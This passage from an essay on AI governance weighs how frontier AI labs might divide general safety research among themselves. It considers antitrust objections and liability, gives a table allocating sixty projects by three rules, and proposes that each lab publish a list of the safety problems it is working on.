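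The critics' objection is strong against common limits or standards. If the three richest labs agreed that every new model needed $50 million of tests, they could easily pay, but a small competitor might not survive. The objection is much weaker against research that the labs publish, because a newcomer could use it without paying. If the labs shared their findings only with one another, the objection would be strong again, because they would have an advantage over outsiders and no duty to help them.

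Teachout's alternative, liability, deals well with a lab's duty to take care over its own products, but it would do less to get general research done. A lab that fears lawsuits will pay for research that protects its own customers, but it gains nothing when a competitor's customers are safer. Liability and some way of dividing general research would therefore work better together than either alone.

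### What a lab owes before anyone assigns the work

Nobody has yet divided general safety research among the labs. Whatever the outcome of the talks, each lab must still test its own models and put safeguards on them.

Uncertainty about how to divide the work is also a poor reason to do no general research. In the earlier example, three labs together owed sixty projects, and each lab's share depended on whether they divided the projects equally, by computing power or by the danger each lab created.

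| Rule for dividing sixty projects | Largest lab | Middle lab | Smallest lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| By computing power | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| By danger | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Least that the lab could owe | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Every lab owes at least ten projects whichever of the three rules is used, so each can start on ten now, and the labs only need to settle who does the other thirty. A lab could owe none if another had agreed to do its share, but no lab has offered to do this.

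If the labs have a duty to coordinate, like the bystanders in David Miller's account of rescue, a lab that offers to divide the work is doing only part of what it owes. Three labs could make sincere offers and spend a year discussing shares without starting any of the sixty projects. An offer is worth more if the lab names the problem it will take, says how many people will work on it and by when, and starts without waiting for the others. If the others refuse to do anything, the lab has a good answer to anyone who asks why the research is incomplete.

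Any lab could publish a list of the safety problems it is working on and update the list whenever it starts or drops one. Antitrust law is no excuse for not doing this, because a lab that acts alone has made no agreement. Competitors would learn much of what they would learn from a formal division of the work. If Google's list showed that it had stopped working on deception, OpenAI could no longer assume that Google was handling the problem.
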